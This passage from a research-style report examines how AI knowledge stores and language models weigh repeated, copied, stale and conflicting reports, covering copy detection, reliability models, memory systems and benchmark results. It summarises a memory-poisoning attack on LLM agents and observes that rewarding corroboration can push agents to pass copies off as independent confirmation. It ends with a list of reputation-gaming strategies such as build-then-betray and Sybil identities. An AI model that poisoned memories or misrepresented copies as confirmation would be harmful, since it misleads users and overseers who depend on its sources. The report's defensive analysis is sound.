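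Detecting copying also requires sources that answer many of the same questions. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores, only 2,916 had ten or more books in common, and the method flagged 508 of those pairs as probable cases of copying. Overlap may be even rarer in a knowledge store, where contributors work on different problems. SAP's system also screens out duplicate memories, which keeps the store tidy but could discard evidence of shared errors unless the system records who submitted each duplicate.

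Even with enough overlap between sources, disguised copying is hard to detect. In simulations by Dong and colleagues, 1,000 sources that copied everything from one false source could not overturn a single true value given by 25 other sources. When the copiers took only half of their other answers from the false source and picked the rest at random, six copiers were enough to overturn a true value.

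Shared errors reveal that reports have one origin, whether one source copied another or both copied a third, so the method doesn't need to establish which happened.

Provenance can reveal a shared origin even without known errors. If ten websites reprint the same press release, tracing them back to it shows that they form one copy chain and should count as one report. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) looked for such chains behind 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao. All the answers had passed an automatic correctness check, but 85 cited several pages that did not provide independent support. The preprint covers only one product, but it shows that a correct answer with several citations may still have only one origin.

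Zhao and colleagues also trained a small language model to judge citations, partly on whether they trace back to at least two independent origins. Its overall ratings matched 84% of those in the team's own test set. That may be accurate enough to flag entries for review, but a model that reads only the retrieved pages can't detect a common source that those pages don't mention.

### What agreement reveals about the sources

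Agreement can also change how much a reader should trust the sources, even if nobody checks the claim. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modeled this with a source that is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, where the reader doesn't know which. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares their model with one by fellow philosopher Erik Olsson.

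Suppose each developer has a 60% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one affirms half of all claims at random. Each developer then affirms 80% of real quirks and 20% of imaginary ones, as before. After one developer affirms the GitHub claim, the chance that they are reliable falls from 60% to 38%, because the claim was unlikely. A second independent affirmation raises it back to 60%, and a third raises it to 71%. Copies of the first affirmation would leave it at 38%. A store that counted copies as corroboration would therefore overrate both the claim and the source that first made it.

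Agreement on an unlikely claim can be especially strong evidence. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose three developers independently name the same error code out of 100 equally likely ones. That code started with a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.2 for the GitHub claim. If each developer again has a 60% chance of being reliable and otherwise picks a code at random, their agreement raises the probability above 0.9999. The GitHub claim reaches only 0.94, because random answers agree far more often when there are two options than when there are 100. The advantage disappears if everyone who guesses picks the same familiar code.

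These results require sources that are independent and at least partly reliable. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann use the same conditions to explain why reports that fit together raise confidence. The conditions matter in court, for example, because jurors often favour the most coherent account of events, as Schubert and Olsson (2013) note in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning*.

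Agreement between independent reports can't make a claim more probable if no report does so alone, because any number of likelihood ratios of 1 still multiply to 1. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that this result doesn't apply when witnesses also agree on incidental details. For example, two agents might mention the same odd spelling in an error message, which they would be unlikely to invent separately.

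Bovens and Hartmann also argued that repeated tests with one tool are sometimes more convincing than single tests with several. If a tool of unknown quality gives several positive results, they support the claim but also suggest that the tool works, since a tool that answered at random would probably have given mixed results. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replies that unreliable sources may be biased rather than random. A broken tool that always reports "passed" would give the same positive results, so repetition would be no sign that it works. With faults of this kind, varied evidence is stronger. Software tests can be faulty in either way, so a store should not treat repeated passes as corroboration until the test is known to be able to report a failure.

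### Judging sources by existing beliefs

In Olsson's model, a source can have any reliability from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). After each report, the reader trusts the source more if the report fits what the reader already believes and less if it doesn't. This requires no outside checks, but it can entrench an error.

Suppose a claim is true, but the reader gives it a probability of only 0.1 and expects the source to be right two-thirds of the time. The source then affirms the claim four times, each time after a separate test. The table compares two ways of calculating the result. Olsson's usual method revises the reader's belief in the claim and trust in the source after each report, then uses the revised figures for the next. The other method considers all the reports together.

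| Reports received | Trust, revised step by step | Belief, revised step by step | Belief, all reports together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

After two reports, the reader thinks the source is wrong more often than right, so each further report that the claim is true counts as evidence against it. Each report links trust in the source to belief in the claim, since the source is probably good if the claim is true and probably bad if it is false. The step-by-step method goes wrong because it ignores this link.

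Considering all the reports together removes this error and makes their order irrelevant. A store can do this if it keeps the reports and recalculates from the beginning. But Merdes and colleagues point out that the reader's initial opinion of the source then has a lasting influence on belief in the claim. The calculation produces a new trust score but doesn't use it to judge the claim.

Their simulations also suggest that revising trust in this way does little to make beliefs more accurate. Readers received ten reports from a source of unknown reliability. Those who revised their trust step by step ended up with beliefs about as close to the truth as those who never revised it. If they began by trusting a source that was usually wrong, they didn't learn to distrust it. Telling them how often claims of that kind are true improved their estimates of the source more than their beliefs about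 the claim.

It can still be reasonable to judge a source by existing beliefs when those beliefs are well founded. A website that places Paris in Germany deserves less trust on other subjects, and a reader can see this without a new check. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares this approach with scoring sources by known outcomes. It finds that in some conditions a reader can misjudge the quality of the evidence and still reach accurate beliefs, while in others no strategy helps much.

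The claims in a knowledge store are often less well supported than a reader's belief that Paris is in France. If a page is out of date, scoring sources by their agreement with it would penalise the first website to report the change, much as voting penalised the only accurate source in the earlier software example. The store can record the conflict and leave all the scores unchanged until somebody checks the claim.

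## Do language models mistake repetition for confirmation?

Many stores use a language model to weigh the reports behind a claim. If three of those reports are copies of one original, the model should give them no more weight together than it would give the original alone. Some models come close to this, but others accept far more false claims when the same report appears several times.

### Copied news reports

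Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) began *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a preprint that also tests a defence of their own, by measuring how common copying is in the news. They compared five-word sequences across 200,000 English articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019, and linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many copies. An AI assistant drafted labels for 150 of the linked pairs, and two of the researchers checked some of them. By these labels, 52 pairs carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

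The team then asked four models to judge 80 lies about invented people, so the models could not check the lies against what they already knew. Each lie came with one or more reports from invented outlets, and the model had to answer true or false. The table shows the share of lies each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
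|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the lies. With two extra copies of a report, Llama 3.2 accepted 52 lies that it had rejected after one report, and it rejected none that it had previously accepted. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance. All four models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as lies, so repetition made them more likely to accept claims without making them more accurate.

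When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it accepted 33% of the lies on one report and 96% on three copies, so the effect does not come from forcing the models to choose between true and false. The lower figures for ten copies are harder to explain. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit before reaching a verdict and were counted as rejections, but excluding them raises its figure only from 50% to 61%.

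The note about a shared source had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. It had too much effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would have accepted about 64% of the lies if it had treated three acknowledged copies as a single report, as it should have. It accepted none, and also rejected every true claim about an invented person. When the three reports were worded differently, a note that they were rewrites of one story cut its acceptance from 100% to 36%. A mistaken note could therefore keep well-supported claims out of a store. A plain table listing each report's outlet and original wire story worked better than the note for Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted 42% and 49% of the lies with it. The table also had no apparent effect on phi4.

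Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion) are small models from 2024, and the Gemini models date from 2025, so their acceptance rates are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### Why other tests find a smaller effect

Tests that include newer models give mixed results. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four models for the illusory truth effect, the human tendency to find repeated statements more believable, by repeating claims in a simulated news feed. Gemma 3 4B showed the effect. Qwen2.5 7B rated repeated claims higher on every quality, including truth, and Llama 3.1 8B rated them slightly truer but worse in other respects. GPT-5 nano, the newest of the four, rated repeated claims no truer and was mildly sceptical of them.

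Kawada and Kellis found that most models largely discount exact repetition. They gave nine models, including two from the 2026 Gemma 4 family, arithmetic problems and a tool message reporting a wrong answer. They repeated the message up to eight times and measured how far it shifted the model's odds from the right answer towards the wrong one. They used the logarithm of the odds because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale, so a model that treated each repeat as a separate calculation would have shifted eight times as far after eight messages as after one. The actual shift after eight messages ranged from 18% smaller to 27% larger than after one.

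The two findings can both hold because the studies presented the repetition differently. Kawada and Kellis repeated one tool's message word for word, whereas Metales and colleagues attributed the copies to different outlets. When they attributed all three copies to one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies, compared with 71% for three outlets. For phi4, the share fell from 90% to 62%, still well above the 21% for a single report. So Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets, and phi4 responded to both the number of outlets and the repetition.

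The tasks also differed. A model can work out a sum for itself, but it can judge a claim about an invented person only from the reports. In the arithmetic test, the first message alone multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by more than two million on average in every model, which may have left little for the repeats to add.

The wording of copies seems to matter as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the lies when given three identical reports and 100% when the three were worded differently. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) summarises an earlier test, *Copies or Sources?*, in which exact copies had no extra effect but less similar versions did, including summaries written by a model. This is a problem for knowledge stores, where a model rewords almost everything it saves. In SAP's system, for example, two developers could submit notes based on the same manual, and the server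 would turn them into two differently worded memories. The screening for duplicates might catch them, but a reader who saw both could not tell from the wording that they came from the same manual.

Even a model that recognises copies may not use that information. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* cites two studies in which models detected signs of a shared origin or an unreliable source but did not use them properly. Kawada and Kellis found the same gap in logic puzzles. Eleven of their twelve models rejected at least 90% of the wrong solutions when asked only to check them. When a message proposed the rejected solutions as answers to the puzzle, the models adopted between 93% and 100% of them. A store could therefore use a model to check, in a separate step, whether two reports share an origin, and ordinary software to remove the duplicate.

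### Showing the model one report from each copy chain

Metales and colleagues propose a defence in which a program groups the reports of a claim into copy chains and shows the judging model only the earliest report in each chain. To test it, they inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. Most of the false claims appeared in one original and ten copies. In a separate test, two sources agreed to make the same false claim without copying each other.

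| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in near-verbatim copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in machine rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies told by arrangement | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

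The first row overstates how well the method works, because the researchers used the same text comparison to choose the copied articles and to detect them. The rows for rewrites don't have this problem. Acceptance of true claims fell only slightly for phi4 but by ten percentage points for Llama 3.2, which had been relying on repetition to accept true claims as well as false ones.

The team tested the Gemini models only in a simulation, where the defence reduced the share of copied lies accepted from 75% to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 63% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing copies can't help much when one report is enough for the model to accept a lie.

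To avoid counting copies as confirmation, a system has to find them. The text comparison found 92% of reprints after the researchers removed the agency's credit, the first line and about the last third of the article. It found none of the 600 rewrites in which three language models kept the content but changed the words.

To catch rewrites, the program also compares names, dates, numbers and quotations. An independent reporter will usually find a new witness or figure, while a machine rewrite mostly keeps the old ones. The program treats a report as a copy if less than 40% of these items are new. This caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, and 74% when phi4 was told to add invented details. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it recognised just 11 of 63 pairs (17%) in which journalists had worked from the same source, such as a press release, because the journalists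 had added their own details.

The method may work less well on the short entries in many knowledge stores. Two developers who separately discover the GitHub quirk will both mention GitHub, GraphQL and the number 200, and perhaps no other names or numbers, so the program would treat the second report as a copy of the first. It would also treat a correction as a copy, since "GitHub's GraphQL API does not always return HTTP 200" contains the same names and number as the claim it corrects. Metales and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish a contradiction from a repetition. A store that kept only the earliest report in each chain would show the error and hide the correction.

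Counting chains without a judge is riskier still. In the simulation, the program had an 8% chance of missing each lightly edited copy. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. A missed copy looks like a second source, so a rule that accepted any claim with two chains let through 57% of the copied lies. It also blocked half of the true claims, because only one source had reported them. Accepting any claim with three reports was worse, since it let through every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims.

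On the real articles, the two-chain rule admitted only 1% of the copied lies, partly because the program could also recognise copies by their resemblance to each other. It still admitted 45% of the lies in rewrites with invented details and 99% of the lies that sources had agreed to tell. Sources that coordinate this way leave no copy to detect, so a store needs other defences against them.

### Tracing reports to the evidence behind them

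Two journalists may rewrite the same press release in very different words, but both articles still depend on that release. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, CSEG-Bench, that groups citations by "evidence root", their term for the act of reporting, measurement or data collection that a source's support comes from. A newspaper that reprints an agency story shares the agency's root. Two reporters who interview witnesses separately have different roots, even if they cover the same event. A page that only summarises other pages has no root of its own, because its support comes from the pages it summarises.

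The benchmark has 1,160 examples, each with a question, a set of retrieved pages and an answer that cites them. The model being tested works through up to six steps. It checks whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two sources support it, and whether those sources trace back to at least two roots. The remaining steps concern how the answer handles agreement and conflict. The model is scored correct if it identifies the first step the answer fails, or finds that the answer passes them all.

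GLM-5.3-Flash did best among the existing open models, with 87% correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 52% with reasoning switched off to 76% at its highest reasoning setting, but Gemma 4 31B fell from 30% to 22% when it reasoned at length. These scores cover all the steps, so they don't measure how well each model recognises a shared origin. The preprint gives no comparable scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three models Zhao and colleagues used to decide which examples to keep.

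The team also used their own small judging model to train another model to write better-supported answers. On 512 questions, the number of answers without a valid citation fell from 186 to 20, but the number that failed because all their sources shared one root rose from 123 to 172. Many answers had evidently improved enough to reach the third step but failed there. For some questions, all the support in the retrieved pages came from one root, so no honest answer could have passed that step. A system that rewards agents for finding corroboration must therefore accept the answer that there is only one source, or it will encourage them to present copies as confirmation.

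### False agreement inside a store

A store can also produce copies of its own. *The Wiki That Thinks*, an essay on Karpathy's design, imagines a company wiki with a page that recommends SHA-256 for storing passwords. SHA-256, a function that turns data into a short code, is a poor choice for passwords because it is so fast that an attacker can test billions of guesses a second. The model that maintains the wiki updates the page on authentication to link to the SHA-256 page, then reads the authentication page when it writes about account security. Soon four pages recommend SHA-256 and cite one another. The wiki's regular check for contradictions finds none, a condition the essay calls "false coherence".

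Karpathy's practice of saving good answers as new pages can add to the problem. Suppose a developer asks the wiki how to store passwords. The model reads the four pages, recommends SHA-256 and saves its answer as a fifth. When the next developer asks, five pages support the answer, though the fifth added no new evidence. A claim's apparent support therefore grows with the number of people who ask about it, and errors on popular subjects are reinforced the most.

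When a correct source later contradicts five pages, a model that counts pages may treat the new source as mistaken because it is outnumbered.

The essay's main remedy is to keep returning to the original sources. It cites the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, by which processing a text can't add information about the original. A model can add knowledge from its training when it writes a page, but it would add the same knowledge, including any mistakes, to every page. The essay also recommends adding dated corrections to a page instead of silently replacing the old text, so later readers can see that the advice changed and why.

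A store can apply the evidence-root rule to its own pages by recording which original sources each page rests on and counting those sources instead of the pages. In the password example, the five pages would then count as one source. A saved answer would add to the count only if the model had consulted a new source to write it. Karpathy's design already includes a dated log of the sources the model reads and the questions it answers, which would help trace pages back to their sources. Comparing the pages with the original source would expose the error if the model had misread that source. But if the source itself recommended SHA-256, the pages would match it, and only another source or a test could correct the wiki.

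Wikipedia has long had a similar problem with circular citations. In 2008 a student, Dylan Breves, edited the article on the coati to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. Newspapers and books repeated the name, and Wikipedia's article later cited a newspaper as evidence for it. Wikipedia's rules forbid citing sources that took their information from Wikipedia, but an editor who finds the name in a newspaper can't easily tell where the reporter got it. If a claim was in Wikipedia before any outside source used it, the later sources may have copied it from there. A knowledge store can make the same comparison if it records when each claim first appeared.

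Machine-written encyclopedias can lengthen these chains. xAI launched Grokipedia, written by its Grok model, in October 2025, with many articles adapted from Wikipedia. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen test questions. An agent that finds the same statement in Wikipedia, Grokipedia and a chatbot's answer may therefore have found three sources repeating one claim. If it saves the statement to a public wiki, it adds a fourth.

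### Second opinions from other models

Models can also make the same mistake without copying each other or reading the same page, because they learned from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from three wrong answers. The more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

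This weakens the common practice of asking a second model to confirm the first. Suppose two models each answer 20% of multiple-choice questions wrongly, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions and will give the same wrong answer on 1.3%. Both will be right on 64%, so about 2% of their agreements will be wrong. Now suppose they find the same questions hard, so that both are wrong on 12%, and that they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They will then share a wrong answer on 7.2% of questions and both be right on 72%, so 9% of their agreements will be wrong. Agreement is still better evidence than one model's answer, but it is wrong more than four times as often as the independent calculation suggests.

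The second model will do even worse if it sees the first model's answer before giving its own. Kawada and Kellis measured how often models adopted wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Llama 3.3 70B adopted its own most common mistake 99% of the time and other wrong answers of similar size 63% of the time. For Gemma 4 31B, which was much harder to mislead, the figures were 65% and 7%. A reviewing model is thus most likely to approve the errors it would have made itself. Asking it to answer before it sees the entry would avoid this influence, though the two models might still make the same mistake. For the GitHub claim, sending a faulty request to the interface and recording the code it returns would be more informative.

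## How should the age of a claim and of a reputation count?

A single rate of decay can't suit both claims and reputations, because the facts that a claim describes can change at a very different speed from the reliability of its source. If GitHub changes its interface a year after a developer tests it, an entry based on that test becomes wrong, although the developer made no mistake and is as reliable as before. Conversely, a website's new owner may fill it with invented stories, while the treaty dates that the old owner published stay correct.

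### When the newest report is outnumbered

Suppose three sources accurately reported a year ago that Ana Ruiz runs a government agency, and this week a fourth source reports that Tom Beck has replaced her. If such posts have a 5% chance of changing hands each month, the chance that Ruiz has stayed for 12 months is 0.95¹², or 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of a change. The new source is right nine times in ten about whether a post has changed hands, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the odds of 46 to 54 by 9 gives about 7.7 to 1, an 88% chance that Ruiz has left.

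Even a hundred accurate reports from last year would establish only who ran the agency then, and there would still be a 46% chance of a change since. At this rate of change, one new report from such a source outweighs any number of old ones once they are a little over two months old. A majority vote doesn't account for age, so it would keep Ruiz by three to one.

A store that scores its sources by the vote would also penalise the only source that reported the change. If a loss removes 30% of a score and a gain closes 10% of the gap to 1, the new source's score would fall from 0.90 to 0.63, and the other three would rise to 0.91. If later evidence about Beck led the store to refute the old entries, those three scores would drop to 0.64, and all four sources would have lost trust for accurate reports.

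### Superseded claims

The store can avoid this by dating its claims. "Ruiz runs the agency" becomes false when she leaves, but "Ruiz ran the agency in October 2025" stays true. When Beck takes over, the store can mark the old claim as superseded, meaning it was true when somebody observed it but is no longer current. A refuted claim was false from the start, and only a refutation should lower the source's score. *Deliberative Curation* similarly gives superseded and retracted entries separate states.

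To tell a superseded claim from one that was always wrong, the store has to check each claim against the facts as of the claim's own date. Otherwise a source that was wrong from the start could escape blame when the facts later changed. If Ruiz never ran the agency, the old report naming Ruiz as head is still an error after Beck's appointment. A source that still lists Ruiz as head after Beck's appointment has also made an error, though it may only be slow to update.

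### A rate for each kind of fact

The answer in the Ruiz example depends on how often such posts change. The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of fact, using invented rates. In each case, one new report from a source that is right nine times in ten contradicts several accurate reports that are a year old.

| Kind of fact | Chance of change per month | Chance of change in a year | Chance that the new report is right |
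|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Head office | 0.5% | 6% | 36% |
| Office-holder | 5% | 46% | 88% |
| Software version | 30% | 99% | 99.8% |

A store can estimate these rates by counting how often its entries of each kind have changed. A constant monthly rate fits scheduled changes poorly, such as the end of a contract or a term of office. The store can record an expiry date for these.

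Existing systems are cruder. SAP's coding memory uses one schedule for every kind of fact, and Dhanyamraju and Raghav say they are still evaluating freshness.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, describe a defence for agents that answer questions about patients' records. The defence lowers the trust score of every memory with age, on the grounds that old information is more likely to be obsolete or corrupted. A patient's blood type, which doesn't change, would lose trust as fast as the name of their ward, which does. In one of their tests, the memory accepted 54 malicious entries with a perfect score of 1.0, and a filter set at 0.5 would have removed none of them. Decay would have lowered the scores of older, correct memories first. Such memories can protect an agent, because when the team gave GPT-4o-mini a few correct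 memories before the attack, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 7%.

### Accurate but slow sources

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, extended truth discovery to facts that change. They collected Manhattan restaurant listings from 12 websites once a week for eight weeks. They phoned the 467 restaurants that at least one site had dropped and found 280 had closed.

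Their method gives each source three scores. *Coverage* is the share of changes that the source picks up, *exactness* is how rarely it makes a wrong update, and *promptness*, which they call freshness, is how quickly it picks up changes. In the table, promptness is the share of those changes that the site picked up by the same weekly check.

| Website | Coverage | Exactness | Promptness | Closed restaurants still listed |
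|---|---|---|---|---|
| MenuPages | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 35 |
| TimeOut | 0.42 | 0.996 | 0.64 | 45 |
| TasteSpace | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 123 |
| DiningGuide | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 52 |

TasteSpace was almost as exact as MenuPages but listed more than three times as many closed restaurants. A single accuracy score would make it look error-prone, though its main fault was slow updating.

To score a source, the method divides its record of each fact into periods, starting a new one whenever the fact or the source's entry changes. In one example, a source lists the wrong employer for a researcher in 2003 and no employer in 2005, corrects the entry in 2007, and misses his move to Microsoft in 2008. Four of the resulting five periods began with a wrong or missing entry, and the source had the right entry by the end of one of those four, so its coverage is 1/4. Two of the five periods ended with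 a wrong entry, so its exactness is 3/5. The correction took two years, which counts against its promptness.

The method then looks for the sequence of changes that best explains what each source updated and what it left alone. If a restaurant closes, a site with TasteSpace's scores has only about a 13% chance (0.44 × 0.30) of removing it the same week. If the site still lists the restaurant, the odds of a closure therefore fall by only 13%, whereas a continued listing on MenuPages would lower them by 56%. If MenuPages removes a restaurant that three independent sites like TasteSpace still list, the removal favours a closure by about 27 to 1 by the method's formulas, and the three unchanged listings reduce this only to 18 to 1.

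In the test, a majority vote at each weekly check found 93% of the closures, but 30% of the restaurants it declared closed were still open. It also recognised only 1,192 of the 5,269 restaurants as ever having existed, because most sites omitted most of them. The full method, which also allows for copying, found 87% of the closures with 14% false alarms and recognised 5,186 restaurants. It needs repeated snapshots, so a store that reads each website once could not learn which sites are slow to update.

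### New dates on old claims

One of the 12 websites, FoodBuzz, added restaurants that had already closed. Dong and colleagues took this as a sign that it had copied old listings from other sites. A store that judges freshness by the date a listing appeared would treat an old listing copied this week as a new observation.

False freshness of this kind can cancel out a correct report. In the agency example, suppose another website that seems as reliable as the new source copies last year's staff list and dates it today. If the store accepts the date, it has one new report naming Beck and one naming Ruiz. These offset each other, so the chance that Ruiz has left falls from 88% back to 46%.

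A machine-written store can by itself make old claims look new. When a model rewrites a wiki page, the page gets a new date, but its claims are no newer than their sources. In Wilson's proposal for cq, an agent can also keep an old claim looking fresh by confirming it after reading about it, without testing it, because each new confirmation postpones the decay of a unit's confidence.

The store can keep the date a fact was last observed separate from the dates of publication and latest edit. A summary should then take its date from the oldest observation it depends on. If an agent finds that a web page hasn't changed since its last visit, that doesn't necessarily mean the claim on the page is still true.

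### Outdated entries in agents' memories

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested how well memory systems handle outdated facts, using real changes in sports teams, public posts and similar facts. The store received each version of a fact in order, followed by a question about the current one. Searching by similarity of wording ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the 468 test questions, because every version matched the question about equally well.

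Murshed then gave the top five results to two older language models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6. The table shows how often each model gave the current answer.

| How the store handled old versions | Qwen, no dates | GLM, no dates | Qwen, dates shown | GLM, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept them all, ranked by similarity | 56% | 61% | 96% | 96% |
| Kept them all, with the newer of the top two first | 33% | 68% | 96% | 94% |
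| Replaced the old version with the new one | 98% | 97% | 98% | 97% |

Putting the newer version first raised the share of searches whose top result was current from 46% to 93%, but it made Qwen's answers worse because the old version was still in the results. When Murshed reversed the order of the results, the same method improved Qwen's answers. Showing the year beside each statement largely solved the problem for both models, and has almost no downside if the dates are right.

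Replacing old versions works without visible dates, but the store must match statements about the same fact. In a store that matched statements by similarity, the share of top results that were current fell from 86% to 51% when later statements used short forms of names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". A wrong match destroys a valid entry. In a smaller test on 150 facts, Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method that edits related memories whenever a new one arrives. With Qwen making the decisions, it deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement did not mention. For 13% of the facts, no version was left in the top results.

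Marking an old entry as superseded is safer, as long as the search uses the mark. Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a graph, correctly marked 157 of 179 superseded facts, but its default search did not use the marks. Qwen gave the current answer to 59% of questions with the default search and 89% when the search put valid facts first.

There is less public evidence about the biggest memory systems. According to *Supersede* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run background processes that rewrite users' memories to keep them current, but none has released a benchmark for this.

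### Corrections that do not spread

A changed fact can also make other entries wrong. Besides the wiki's page on the agency's leadership, other pages may tell readers to send complaints to Ruiz or to get her approval for a contract. Suppose ten pages depend on her appointment and the model that maintains the wiki has an independent 90% chance of correcting each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The model may later read a page it missed and restore the old name elsewhere.

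Language models often fail to recognize when new information undermines an old memory without openly contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios. It gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work and, months later, a broken leg. An assistant planning the user's commute should then not suggest cycling, although the user never said that they had stopped. Each scenario comes with a direct question about the old memory, a request that wrongly assumes it still holds, and a request that depends on noticing the change. The best model answered 55.2% correctly. Models often found the new information but failed to act on it. The tests included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so later models may do better.

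*PACMI* (2026) proposes a memory system that follows links from a changed memory to the memories that depend on it, and keeps the old versions to answer questions about the past. But in its tests, the benchmark supplied the initial links. A real store would have to record them itself, for example by having the writer list the entries it used for each new page.

The links should also record the reason for the change. If Beck has replaced Ruiz, a page about last year's decisions can stay as it is, and only pages about the present need checking. If Ruiz never ran the agency, every page that relied on the claim is suspect.

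### Forgetting a source's record

A plain beta score assumes that a source always has the same chance of being right, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. Jøsang and Ismail relax this assumption with a forgetting factor. Each time a new result arrives, they multiply the source's counts of confirmed and refuted claims by the factor, then add the new result. With a factor of 0.95, the latest result counts as 1, the one before it as 0.95, and each earlier one as 0.95 times the one after it. These weights add up to no more than 1 / (1 − 0.95), or 20, so even a long record gives the score at most 20 claims' worth of evidence.

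With starting counts of 1 that don't fade, a source with a long and perfect record scores 21/22, or 0.95. Its 20 confirmations then shrink by 5% with each lie. After 14 lies, fewer than ten are left and the score is below 0.5. Without forgetting, falling that far took 200 lies in the earlier example. The table shows how the factor affects the score's response to lies and how long the store remembers them.

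| Forgetting factor | Effective record | Lies until a perfect source scores 0.5 or less | Later results until a lie loses 95% of its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 claims | 4 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 20 claims | 14 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 100 claims | 69 | 299 |

A forgetting factor that quickly lowers the reputation of a source that turns unreliable also quickly erases the record of its false claims. Because the forgetting depends on the number of results and not on time, a source that gets credit for 60 trivial true claims a day can almost clear its record within a day. Jøsang and Ismail recommend setting the factor according to how fast the source is likely to change.

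Records can also fade with time, which matters when the store hasn't checked a source for a while. Suppose a source with counts of 18 and 2, and so a score of 0.90, goes unchecked for a year. If the store lowers the score by 5% a month, it falls to 0.49, as though the source were wrong about half the time, even though nobody has found a new error. *Deliberative Curation* instead shrinks both counts by the same proportion, so the score stays at 0.90 but becomes less certain. If the counts shrink to a quarter, 4.5 and 0.5, the standard deviation rises from 0.07 to 0.12. The next refutation then lowers the score to 0.75, compared with 0.86 if the record had not faded.

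This second approach is better because an old record is weaker evidence about a source but doesn't suggest that the source has become worse. But if the counts shrink too far, for example to a hundredth (0.18 and 0.02), a single refutation takes the score from 0.90 to 0.15. The store can prevent this by letting only the source's own results fade and keeping the starting counts fixed. If no new results arrive for a long time, the score then drifts towards the average for sources of that kind.

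But that drift toward the average also helps a dishonest source. If the average is 0.8, a source that has fallen to 0.10 can recover most of its reputation by doing nothing. The store can therefore keep a separate, lasting record of deliberate deception and base privileges on that record.

The date of a change in a source is often known, as when a testing tool gets a new version, a company replaces the model behind an agent, or a website is sold. The store can shrink the source's counts on that date and check the source more often for a while. It should be slower to clear a bad record when the only evidence of new management is the source's own announcement.

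## How are reputation and corroboration gamed?

A dishonest source can recover some of its reputation by waiting for a bad record to fade. People who know how a store calculates its scores can manipulate them much more. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) consider three threats to reputation systems: users who start afresh to escape a bad record, careless or dishonest feedback, and feedback from fake accounts. A knowledge store also faces sources that earn or buy a good record to misuse it. The table sorts the main strategies by the signal they exploit.

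| Signal | Strategies |
|---|---|
| A source's own record | Build-then-betray; true claims on trivial subjects and lies on important ones; purchase of a trusted name |
| The starting score for newcomers | A new identity after exposure |
| Judgements by other members | Mutual endorsement; false refutation of rivals |
| Agreement between sources | Sybil identities |

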